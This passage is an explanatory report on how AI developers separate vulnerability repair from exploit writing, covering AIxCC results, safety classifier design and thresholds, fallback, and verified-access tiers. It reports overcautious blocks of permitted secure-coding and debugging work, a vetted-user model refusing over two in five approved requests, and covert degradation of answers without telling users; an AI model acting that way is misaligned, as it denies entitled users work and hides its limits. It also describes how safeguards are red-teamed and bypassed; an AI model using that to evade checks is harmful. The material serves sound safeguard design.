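| Judgement on whether a code scanner's warning is real | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle linking everything about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

In the semifinal, a team had to supply its own proof with each patch. This disadvantaged systems that were good at patching but weak at discovery, so the organisers dropped the rule for the final and tested each patch against the proofs from all the teams. A patch still needed a proof, but the system that wrote it no longer had to make one. Similarly, the parser's maintainer doesn't need a new proof for (b), because the user has already sent a picture that serves as one. For (d), the search for more unchecked copies, nobody has a picture yet, so the model would have to make one.

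In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, seven systems worked on their own for about 143 hours. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that together they found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43, submitting patches in 45 minutes on average. A year earlier, teams had found 37% of the planted flaws. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11 of them. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that three of those 11 patches came without a proof that the flaw was real.

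The average cost was about $152 per successful task. A proof, a patch, a judgement on a warning and a bundle each counted as a task, so taking one flaw from discovery to repair probably cost more. Most of the planted flaws were hand-written imitations of old ones, and these imitations may be easier to find than flaws that have gone unnoticed for years.

Automatic checks weren't enough here either, and the organisers reviewed the patches by hand afterwards. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, by the contest's winner, Team Atlanta, cites a later test in which a 2025 coding agent correctly fixed 33 of the same 63 flaws. Roughly four in ten of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. Even so, the contest is good evidence that finding, confirming and repairing flaws on a large scale doesn't require a separate stage for writing attacks.

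### Judging severity without writing the attack

Request (e) can mean several things. The maintainer may want to know whether a stranger's picture can reach the faulty code, and whether the file's creator controls how many bytes the parser writes past the buffer and what those bytes contain. The answers are enough to decide how urgent the fix is. If a messaging app opens every incoming picture with this parser, and the sender chooses the extra bytes, the maintainer should fix the overflow today.

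The next question is what lies in memory after the buffer and how someone could use it to take control. Answering it would make the severity rating more certain, but would also begin (f). A model could reasonably give a rating and its reasons without answering that question. If the severity is uncertain, the maintainer can treat the flaw as serious, because adding one comparison takes less time than working out how severe the flaw is.

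That advice works less well when a fix is expensive or involves many organisations. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz used AI models to find a flaw in PHP, which a large share of websites depend on. According to the timeline in Willison, they confirmed over the next two days that someone without an account could run code on sites built with Drupal, a widely used publishing system, and then confirmed the same for WordPress, another such system. They reported the flaws to PHP on 24 August.

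A crash in PHP alone couldn't have shown that so many websites were at risk, so the confirmation gave PHP a good reason to treat the report as urgent. PHP acknowledged the report four weeks later, on 21 September, so a demonstrated attack doesn't guarantee a quick answer. Still, a company like Wiz has a better claim to (f) than the parser's maintainer does.

### What an attacker learns from the fix

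Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can see from the patch which check was missing. If the maintainer publishes the regression test too, attackers don't have to make their own file that crashes older versions.

Willison reports that a video helped people develop exploits for the PHP flaws faster, and that these exploits circulated more widely on 21 October, the day PHP released its patches. Anyone who waited until the weekend to update left their systems exposed while exploits were circulating.

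Models also do better at attacks when they know more about the flaw. *BountyBench* (2025) tested agents on 25 real systems with 40 flaws that had earned bug bounties. The agents performed better as they were given more information, which ranged from nothing to the specific vulnerability. A patch and an advisory give an attacker much of that information.

Success rates have risen since, and in Anthropic's Firefox tests Mythos 5.1 turned known crashes into working exploits in nearly every trial. Some of this success may come from memorization. Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of the agents' patches for an older set of public flaws closely matched the historical fix, and a model that has memorized a fix may also have memorized published attacks.

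Time and cost are unlikely to stop many attackers. Cohen estimated that Mythos Preview would need less than a day per exploit, and GPT-6.2 Astra typically broke into AISI's hardest test network for less than $200, even though it had to find its own way in. An attacker who starts from a published patch can skip that search, so a single exploit should often cost less, though some flaws are much harder to exploit than others.

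These results support restricting (f) most firmly in the days after a patch comes out, but only weakly support restricting (c). Once the patch is public, refusing to write the picture that triggers the crash delays an attacker only by the time it takes to make one by hand.

### Markers that a developer can observe

A developer can't see what a user will do with an answer, but it can often see what the code does, where it runs and what the user asks the model to improve. Each of four markers separates most proofs from most exploits:

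| Marker | Proof of concept for the parser | Exploit for the parser |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | The parser crashes, or the sanitizer reports the overflow | The program runs instructions that the attacker put in the picture |
| Place | A test harness on the user's own machine | Somebody's running service |
| Reliability | The same check fails every time | The picture takes control often enough to be worth sending |
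| Portability | One test build | The versions people have installed, with their protections switched on |

Effect is the most useful of these markers, and it matches the contest's definition of a proof. It fails when triggering the bug already gives the attacker control. Four of the six vulnerabilities in Mierczuk and colleagues' study let an attacker run code. In Spring AI's case, the program treats the user's text as instructions, so even the smallest input that demonstrates the flaw has to run something. A ban on anything that achieves control would deny Spring AI's maintainers a regression test. The marker would also let some attacks through, because sometimes a crash is all the attacker wants. If a hospital's image server opens its whole queue each time it restarts, one image that crashes it can keep it offline.

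It is easy to see where the code will run when an agent is about to send something to an outside address, and OpenAI already refuses some verified defenders at that point. But this check doesn't help against an attacker who perfects the exploit on a private copy first. Honest testers of web software also often work at a web address, and a company's test site may look just like someone else's online shop. A local harness therefore shouldn't be enough to permit (f), and nobody should be treated as a criminal just because the address is unfamiliar.

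A request for reliable crashing is a misleading sign that someone wants a usable exploit. A regression test that fails only sometimes is a bad test, so a maintainer may well ask the model to make the picture crash the old parser every time. A developer should worry about a request to make the takeover work more often, because a maintainer has little use for that after confirming the flaw. An unreliable exploit can still be dangerous. One that succeeds once in twenty tries is nearly useless against a person who would notice nineteen crashes, but it works well enough against a server that restarts automatically without alerting anyone.

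Portability has a similar weakness as a sign of an exploit. The maintainer has to list the affected versions in the advisory, so trying the same picture on ten old releases is routine work, while an attacker targeting one company needs an exploit for only the version it runs. A better sign is whether the request involves bypassing the protections that compilers and operating systems add to make memory errors harder to exploit. Exploit writers often have to do this, but someone fixing the parser has no reason to. People who build those protections also need to bypass them for testing, but they are few enough for an AI developer to verify individually.

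One common compromise is to allow an exploit if its effect is harmless, such as opening the calculator. This makes sense for Spring AI, because a test that writes a fixed word to a temporary file is the minimum needed to demonstrate the flaw, and an attacker who has the trigger has already done the difficult part. It would be a mistake for the image parser, where the difficult part is getting from the overflow to control of the program. An attacker given a picture that opens the calculator could change it to run something harmful instead.

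The amount of work needed to get from triggering the bug to gaining control is therefore a better guide than the final effect. When almost no work is needed, as in Spring AI, the model should write the harmless demonstration, since withholding it would mostly hurt the maintainers. If a lot is needed, as in the parser, the model should write as many images that crash it as the maintainer wants, but refuse to go further without verified access. This rule will misjudge flaws that look hard to exploit but turn out to be easy. To apply the rule, the model has to make the judgement in (e) even when the user hasn't asked for it.

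## Turning the written scope into a classifier

Suppose a developer's written scope is that anyone may use its model to fix, test and search source code, but only verified users may ask for code that takes control of a program. Staff could not read millions of conversations quickly enough to enforce this, so the developer trains a safety classifier. The classifier will sometimes block permitted requests and sometimes allow restricted ones, and the developer can partly choose which mistake it makes more often.

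### From rules to training examples

Anthropic calls the rules behind a classifier its *constitution*. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how staff rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to spell out harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. The process took several weeks and cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests.

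A cyber classifier can go through the same steps, though probably with a smaller gain. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked, so many requests were easy to unblock, such as questions about symptoms and lab results. Bug fixing is much closer to the kind of help that should stay restricted.

A constitution also needs more detail than a scope written for people. A security professional who reads "exploit development" can guess that it doesn't include an ordinary regression test. A classifier learns the difference from examples on both sides of each line, and the most useful pairs differ in only one respect. For the image parser, they might look like this:

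| Boundary | Allowed request | Restricted request |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering or using the flaw | Make a picture that overflows the buffer, to test the fix | Make a picture that overflows the buffer and then runs a command |
| Rating or planning | Say whether the sender controls the bytes that land outside the buffer | Say which data to overwrite in order to take control |
| Whose machines | Check our own server list for the old version | Find strangers' servers that run the old version |

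Both columns need the same vocabulary. If the word "exploit" appears only in restricted examples, the classifier will learn to react to the word, and the developer will have accidentally built a topic test. Early complaints about Fable 5 fit that pattern. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, who said that the model rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". It also cites the security researcher Matt Suiche, who found that asking for secure code set off the safeguards. Anthropic lists secure coding as benign, so that block contradicted its written scope. A few complaints don't establish how often such blocks happen, and a deliberately cautious threshold could also have caused them.

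For the cyber classifiers, Anthropic collected exchanges that broke its rules and made variants that resembled the bypass attempts it was most concerned about. It then repeatedly added attacks generated by automated red-teamers, which are AI systems that try to get past the safeguards. It gave extra weight to long tasks performed by agents because those make widespread abuse possible.

That account, from Fable 5's system card, covers only harmful tasks. The harmless training examples need to include long tasks too, because a classifier that has seen many long attacks and few long repairs may learn to treat long debugging sessions as suspicious. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers on the type of system that Fable 5 uses, suggests that training data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers.

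### A quick check, then a slower one

Fable 5's cyber safeguards work in two stages. The first is a *probe*, which screens all traffic using *activations*, the large sets of numbers a model computes as it processes text. The probe multiplies the activations by weights learned in training and adds up the results to give a suspicion score. Anything suspicious goes to the second stage, a classifier that is a separate language model. The system combines the results of both stages to decide whether to block the conversation.

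The probe takes little compute because it reuses numbers the main model has already computed. For a mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per *token* (a word or part of a word), while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. A developer can therefore run the probe on everything, and can make it oversensitive because a false alarm at this stage leads only to a second check.

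The same researchers tested a two-stage system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic. The system screened for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not cyber. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so about 99% of escalated exchanges passed the second check. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000.

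A cyber classifier would have difficulty matching 0.05%. Many programmers deal with memory errors every week, whereas few people discuss nerve agents at work, so the second stage receives far more legitimate requests that resemble restricted ones.

Using two different kinds of check also helps because each can catch some attacks the other misses. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe and classifier let through fewer attacks than using either alone. The final combined score gave the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45.

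Training a probe to judge a conversation in progress raises a serious problem for maintenance. An attacker and the parser's maintainer may begin identically, by opening the file, building the parser and reproducing the crash. Because the training labels apply to whole exchanges, a simple method would teach the probe to give every crash investigation an intermediate suspicion score.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to prevent this. They averaged the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd token couldn't trigger a flag. They also gave the most weight in training to the positions where the probe's harm score was highest. Training then barely penalizes the probe for rating the shared opening as harmless, but heavily penalizes it for a high harm score in an exchange that stays harmless.

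### What the classifier should judge

A classifier can judge the prompt, the output, the whole exchange or what an agent does. The choice matters most when a vulnerability turns up in the middle of other work. Suppose the parser's maintainer asks a coding agent to make thumbnails load faster. While reading a dozen files and measuring where the time goes, the agent notices that the thumbnail code copies pixels without checking how many there are, though nobody asked it to look for flaws.

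| What the classifier judges | What it sees | Likely result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A request for faster thumbnails | Allow | It can't anticipate what the agent will find |
| Output alone | A note about an overflow, and a new length check | Possibly block, because the note reads like a vulnerability report | It lacks the reason for the work |
| Whole exchange | The request, the note and the check together | Allow | It costs more to run |
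| Actions | Edits, test runs and network connections | Allow, unless the agent starts to build an attack | The pattern may become clear only late |

Judging the whole exchange also seems to make safeguards harder to get past. Cunningham and colleagues compared this approach with a system that judged prompts and outputs separately. Testers found 13 serious bypasses of that system in 695,000 attempts and two bypasses of the exchange classifier in 226,000, about half the rate. Two bypasses are too few to make that ratio precise, but a convincing explanation for the lower rate is that a disguised answer is easier to recognise next to the question it answers.

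The maintainer benefits from the same context, since a note about an overflow looks less alarming after a request for faster thumbnails. But what the agent does with the flaw is better evidence than the opening request, because an attacker can make the same request, and a classifier that relied too much on it would be back to testing stated intent.

Fable 5's classifiers appear to respond to this kind of evidence. On ExploitBench, where the model has up to 300 turns to build an exploit from a known flaw, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. The testing firm 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware past very similar safeguards on Claude Opus 4.8. It found that they detected individual risky words and also the broader pattern of an operation once enough pieces had appeared together. This suggests that the thumbnail job is less likely to be flagged, because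 it contains only one of those pieces. A maintainer who spends a day reproducing crashes, rating severity and making thirty test pictures supplies more of them, and so may be more likely to be flagged.

The delay is a drawback because the model did an average of 27 turns of work before being flagged. But in the early turns, an agent would mostly be reading code and reproducing the crash, which gives an attacker little help. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 made no progress on its cyber evaluations with blocking switched on, so a late flag can still come in time.

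In the thumbnail job, the agent should add the missing check, tell the maintainer about the flaw and go back to the thumbnails. If a classifier stopped the agent as soon as the agent noticed the flaw, the maintainer would be left with slow thumbnails and an overflow they didn't know about. If the agent tried to take control of the program after fixing the flaw, to confirm how serious it was, the developer could block that step and keep the repair. A classifier that judges only the opening prompt can't allow the repair while blocking the later step.

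### The threshold and the safety margin

A classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *B* the cost of a false positive and *H* the harm that a block prevents. Allowing the request has an expected cost of *pH*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*. Blocking is the cheaper choice when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to:

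*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If allowing a harmful request is 99 times as bad as blocking a legitimate one, the developer should block any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. Of every 100 requests right at that threshold, 99 are legitimate. The safety margin is the range of requests that are probably harmless but still blocked, which in this example are those with a 1% to 50% chance of being harmful.

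Anthropic explains that, in practice, a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the classifier. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin catches more harmful requests and also weakens bypasses, because many bypasses get only slightly past the boundary, where the content they reach is probably harmless.

The margin makes it harder to tell a precaution from a mistake. Anthropic lists debugging as benign and attributes any blocks of benign work to false positives within the margin, so nearly every error can be described as a precaution. A developer could avoid this by listing the harmless requests it intends to block, such as simple searches for flaws, and counting a block of any other harmless request as an error.

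*H* covers only the harm that the block prevents, so it is close to zero when uplift is low, even if the eventual attack is severe. It also varies by task. For the parser, *H* is small for the regression test in (c) and large for the exploit in (f), so a single threshold will be too strict for (c) or too loose for (f). Separate thresholds for each category would follow the rule more closely.

The score is also rarely a true probability. If half the training examples are harmful but perhaps only one in ten thousand real requests is, the raw score will greatly overstate the danger in real traffic. Developers can avoid this problem by setting the threshold to produce a chosen refusal rate. For most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds that refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This makes systems easy to compare, but a classifier that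 refuses 0.1% of general conversation could still block a large share of requests from people who repair memory errors professionally.

### One million requests

An invented case shows how quickly the costs grow. Suppose that a million requests include 100 harmful ones, 19,900 from people doing legitimate security work and 980,000 for ordinary coding. The developer can choose between two thresholds for the same classifier:

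| Result | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 95 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Legitimate security requests blocked | 1,990 (10%) | 5,970 (30%) |
| Ordinary coding requests blocked | 980 (0.1%) | 4,900 (0.5%) |
| All legitimate requests blocked | 2,970 | 10,870 |
| Share of blocks that stop something harmful | 3.1% | 0.9% |

The stricter threshold catches four more harmful requests and blocks 7,900 more legitimate ones, or 1,975 for each extra catch. This is hard to see from the average of about 110 legitimate requests blocked per catch, because the first 95 catches required blocking far fewer.

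By the rule above, the stricter threshold is worthwhile only if *H* is more than 1,975 times *B*. If a false positive wastes ten minutes of a programmer's time, worth $15, each extra catch must prevent about $30,000 of harm on average. Blocking a working exploit for software that hospitals depend on could easily prevent more than that, but blocking help with an attack would not if another model would have supplied the same help five minutes later.

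Almost half of the extra blocks (3,920) fall on ordinary coding, even though the error rate there is only 0.5%, so programmers who never think about security would notice the change. This also suggests that better training would help most on ordinary code. If the developer could keep the stricter threshold's 99 catches but bring the error rate on ordinary code back down to 0.1%, each extra catch would mean blocking 995 more legitimate requests instead of 1,975.

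These figures depend on the number of harmful requests, which a developer can't count directly because it doesn't see the ones its classifier misses. If only ten of the million requests were harmful instead of 100, and the rates stayed the same, each extra harmful request caught would mean wrongly flagging about ten times as many harmless ones.

### Refusal, fallback and silent degradation

After a flag, the system can refuse, hand the request to a weaker model or secretly give a worse answer. In Anthropic's apps, flagged requests to Fable 5 went automatically to Opus 4.8, and the user saw which model had replied. Programs that call the model directly got a refusal by default, with a machine-readable reason, but their developers could turn on automatic fallback. An agent working overnight on the parser needs that setting because a single false positive could otherwise stop it until morning.

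Fallback reduces the loss from each false positive. If that loss falls from $15 to $3, each extra catch in the invented case has to prevent only about $6,000 of harm, so the developer can justify a wider margin. But fallback also reduces *H*, because the attacker still gets whatever help the weaker model will give, so its safety depends on that model. The weaker model may also receive the earlier conversation. If Fable's notes already describe a subtle flaw, Opus can continue from them, and the developer has withheld less than it intended.

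thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends the cautious settings by arguing that the realistic alternative to falling back to Opus about 5% of the time was using Opus all of the time. That is a good answer for someone who writes websites and occasionally trips the classifier. It is a poor one for a maintainer whose flagged requests are the hard ones, for which they wanted the stronger model in the first place.

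OpenAI leaves more of the choice to the user. When a flagged request needs extra safety checks, which can take time, the user can retry with a faster but possibly less capable model, according to OpenAI's help page. The rules for programs that call its models directly can be harsher. According to *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily limit access to a model while it reviews suspicious activity, and it expects to flag some defensive work by mistake. A maintainer flagged by mistake could also lose access to the model for unrelated work.

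Anthropic has tried silent degradation in a different domain. When Fable 5 launched, its cyber and biology fallbacks were visible, but it gave weaker answers, without telling users, to requests for help building frontier AI models. Anthropic disclosed this in the 319-page system card and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers objected within hours, including some safety specialists who usually side with the company. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible.

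In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic explained its original reasoning that visible safeguards take time to build because people can probe them, so they have to be robust. It said invisible safeguards can be narrower and produce very few false positives. Invisible safeguards do have an advantage, since every visible block gives an attacker some information about where the boundary lies.

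For software repair, though, secrecy is dangerous. A deliberately weakened patch might stop the supplied crash without removing the flaw, as many patches in *PatchBench* did, and the maintainer would release it and tell users they were safe. A maintainer who sees a refusal at least knows the work isn't done and can ask a colleague or use another tool.

Developers also need users to see the notice. Users can't report a false positive they don't know about, so without a notice the developer loses some of its best evidence about where the classifier goes wrong. Users also have reason to suspect the classifier whenever an answer is poor, even when it wasn't involved. A notice that names the model that replied and the general category, such as cybersecurity, gives the maintainer enough to act on without revealing exactly what triggered the classifier.

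### What a block reveals about the code

Even a brief notice can reveal something about the software. If the agent edits eleven files without trouble and then triggers a cyber block while making a routine speed improvement to the twelfth, a sensible maintainer will read that file closely. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* makes the general point that defenders can interpret and act on such signals.

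Attackers can draw the same conclusion about open-source code, although the signal is unreliable because 4,900 ordinary coding requests would also set off the classifier under the stricter threshold in the invented case. How much a block reveals depends on what caused it. The high-uplift rule reveals the most, because a classifier that applied it perfectly would block only when the model had found a flaw that other models would miss. A rule that blocks every search of a compiled program reveals nothing, because it applies whether or not the program has a flaw.

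## Giving verified users a wider scope

Some requests depend on a fact that isn't in the conversation, however well a developer trains its classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", where the answer could lead to a patch or be the first step of an attack. For the image parser, this is request (d), and only the word "my" distinguishes the maintainer's request from one by anyone else who has downloaded the source.

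A developer can look for the missing fact before the conversation starts by checking who the user is and what work they do. *Verified access* gives a wider scope to users who pass this check. In the threshold rule, the check lowers *p*, the probability that a request is harmful. Suppose that giving exploit code to an attacker is 1,000 times as bad as refusing it to an honest tester. The developer should then block if more than about one request in 1,000 is harmful. If one in 100 unverified people who ask for (f) is an attacker, but only one in 10,000 vetted testers is, the developer should refuse the unverified people and help the testers, even though both want the same code.

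Those rates are invented, and a developer has to estimate its own by watching what verified users do. Verification also makes misuse riskier for the user, because the developer knows who owns the account.

### Anthropic's three tiers

The Cyber Verification Program first appeared in April 2026 as a footnote to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). For its first six months it had a single level of access, limited to Opus and Sonnet models. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers and added the Mythos models. These are Anthropic's current terms:

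| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work permitted | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, ranking and confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests, attack simulation, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
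| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual who applies for Defense Access shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes their security work. The image parser's maintainer could apply with an ordinary paid plan.

Applicants for Red Team Access must show that attacking systems is their job. A testing firm can do so with one credential in its own name, such as a recent CVE credit or a recognised accreditation. An in-house team needs proof of its company's security programme, details of the team, and evidence of skill such as certifications or conference talks. The team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every application with the US government,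 and applicants must explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Members of Project Glasswing move into this tier.

Verified accounts are attractive to thieves, so the tiers also come with security requirements. An API key, the password that a program uses to call a model, works for anyone who copies it, so Defense users must replace theirs at least every seven days. They must also use a second login factor. From 15 December 2026 they will have to stop using API keys and use a login method that resists phishing. Red Team Access adds company-controlled devices, limits on outbound network connections and background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection.

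Anthropic also requires data retention, so it keeps a record of what members do to look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal work.

At every tier, Anthropic bans mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, damage in the physical world, extortion, election interference, and any request that states a malicious purpose. The ban on denial of service needs careful enforcement because security advisories commonly describe a crash like the parser's as a denial-of-service flaw, and a maintainer who repeats the phrase isn't planning an attack.

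Passing the identity check doesn't guarantee approval. For example, under an earlier October version of the terms, Anthropic may turn away an organisation whose main business is outside cyber defence or that could be legally forced to hand over its access. The company is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days.

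### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced more tiers and an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work and to analyse compiled software. In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Its current help page treats Daybreak Access and Trusted Access for Cyber as the same programme.

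In the React example that OpenAI published in May, GPT-5.5 refused by default to write a proof of concept, though it might offer an unverified user a scanner that checks which version is installed. It wrote the proof of concept for a verified defender but refused to attack a live address, and offered to help check systems the defender owned instead. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to attack the address, although the successful run that OpenAI published was against a deliberately vulnerable local test server.

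Behind these differences are two layers of safeguards: the classifiers, and the model's own training, which makes it refuse some tasks even when the classifiers are off. When Daybreak Blue launched, it removed the first layer from GPT-5.6 Sol but left the second. Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to find and exploit flaws better. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each option completed advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login:

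| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference here because the test consists of the kind of work that OpenAI reserves for Red. It doesn't cover ranking vulnerabilities, analysing malware or checking patches, which are the main reasons to apply for Blue. The 57.3% is more surprising. OpenAI had already vetted that model's users and approved them for this work, but the model still refused more than two in five such requests.

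Blue currently reduces refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol but leaves the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's 92% test result for proof-of-concept requests to Astra under Blue therefore doesn't describe what Blue users get today, though OpenAI says it is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to them. Anthropic instead gives even its lowest tier access to the Mythos models but restricts the tasks they can be used for. A stronger model with a narrow scope is probably more useful to a maintainer looking for a subtle flaw than a weaker model with a wide scope.

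Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and protect their account with a physical security key. Willison (2026) noted in April that the identity check involved a photo of a government ID, processed by another company, Persona. Organisations go through a business check, also run by Persona.

Approval takes effect only when an administrator turns Daybreak on for particular users or projects. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* suggests testing the setup with the same React request. In the sample result, the vulnerable version writes a harmless marker and the patched version rejects the same input. The file OpenAI uses to check a security team's special access is therefore much like a regression test, which an ordinary maintainer might want for (c).

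### The seven requests by tier

Neither company has rated the seven parser requests, so the ratings in the table below are estimates based on their published terms. They assume the user has a model whose safeguards change with the tier. The last request appears twice because the terms depend on whose systems the user is looking for.

| Request | No verification | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
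|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Explain the crash | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| (b) Find the cause and fix it | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| (c) Write a regression test | Usually allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| (d) Search for the same mistake | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| (e) Judge whether an attacker could control memory | Unclear | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
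| (f) Write code that takes control | Block | Probably block | Allow | Probably block | Allow |
| (g) Find the user's own exposed systems | Unclear | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| (g) Find other people's exposed systems | Unclear | Only with permission | Only with permission | Only with permission | Only with permission |

Specialized Access would give the same results as Red Team Access, since an image parser isn't a power grid.

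The lowest tiers help the maintainer most with (e), because both companies list vulnerability triage among the uses of those tiers, and triage means deciding things like whether the overflow needs a fix today. It is less certain how the companies treat (f). Anthropic puts "validation" in Defense Access and exploit development in Red Team Access, but confirming that a flaw is serious may take a little of both. The React example has the same difficulty, because a proof of concept for that flaw has to run the attacker's code.

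In the last row, the terms at every tier forbid searching servers without permission, but a classifier with looser rules for verified accounts may fail to identify whose servers they are.

### Security results without open access to the model

A developer can also avoid having to judge users' requests by offering a tool that doesn't accept any. Anthropic uses the term *constrained product* for tools, such as Claude Security, whose customers can't instruct the model or see its raw output.

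After Claude Security returns its findings and suggested fixes, the user can make the repair in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with whichever models their organisation already has. A person must approve every patch. Anthropic argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because an attacker can try to steer the model, and that a product which returns only patches or alerts is much safer.

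This reasoning is sound for (f) but weaker for (d), where the output is a list of flaws. The handover to Claude Code also brings back the original problem. If the suggested fix for the parser is wrong, the maintainer has to ask an ordinary model why, and the ordinary classifiers apply to that conversation.

When Mythos 5 came to Claude Security in August, only Enterprise customers could use it, which didn't help volunteers. OSS Scanner, the free service that examined curl, suits them better. It regularly scans projects with Anthropic's strongest models (Anthropic, 2026), and because it works directly with each project, its findings go to people who can merge a fix.

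Other companies can build constrained products on Claude too, but they need Defense Access and a separate approval for each product. They can also offer a *managed service*, in which their own staff operate the model and the customer gets only reviewed results. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for either in about a week. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts, because a single approval would then cover thousands of unchecked people. OpenAI likewise doesn't let Daybreak members pass their access on to customers, and has a separate partner programme for companies that want to serve outsiders.

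### People who don't know they need to apply

Verification helps people who think of themselves as doing security work. Someone who is making thumbnails load faster has no reason to look for a cyber programme, and may not understand why the model stopped. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, the German blogger van de Meer (2026) supports the restrictions but describes running into them while investigating an ordinary crash in the FreeBSD operating system. Van de Meer, an experienced security researcher, recognised the notice and applied that day, but many programmers would just switch models.

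Employees may not be able to apply themselves, because Anthropic accepts one application per organisation, from an administrator. On Team plans, approval covers everyone, which helps programmers who never asked for it, but Enterprise administrators have to assign access by role. Anthropic advises them to include developers who do "security-adjacent work" and leave out everyone else. Those groups are hard to separate in advance because any bug may turn out to be a vulnerability.

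Both companies reply that ordinary developers don't need verification, because the public models already support code review and patching. Anthropic adds that it is still working to reduce false positives for secure coding, which is the right remedy. If a safeguard blocks a request that the written scope allows, the company should fix the safeguard instead of asking the programmer to verify their identity. Otherwise a verification programme can hide the fault, because the people most likely to complain get verified and no longer encounter it.

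### The price of being checked

According to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), specialists who join Anthropic's programme accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters. Some specialists have good reasons not to join. A maintainer who works under a pseudonym would have to give a company their real name. A security team that investigates unpatched flaws may not want another firm to hold a record of them, since a leak would give attackers a list of targets.

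Anthropic says it can't detect misuse in conversations it doesn't keep. In April, OpenAI similarly warned that permissive models might come with limits on zero retention, particularly for customers who reach them through another company's platform. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control, which would reduce the risk from a leak at Anthropic. Until then, firms whose contracts forbid retention must get an exemption or go without access. OpenAI handles retention separately from Daybreak approval and can grant zero retention for some projects, generally with extra safety processing for its most capable cyber model.

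Account security also has drawbacks. OpenAI requires individual members to give up password logins and standard email recovery, and warns that those who lose every key may never recover their accounts. Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* argues that software-based logins are too easy to bypass. Yubico sells hardware keys, but the argument is reasonable for accounts that can be used to produce exploits.

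Independent researchers face a stricter limit, because neither company lets individuals apply for the tier that covers exploit development. This is probably because an organisation can provide background checks and managed devices, which one person mostly can't. As a result, a freelancer with twenty years of experience gets a narrower scope than a junior employee on an approved team. Registering a company may help, since a firm with a recent CVE credit in its own name has the evidence Anthropic asks for, though that doesn't guarantee approval.

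### Who decides who may defend themselves

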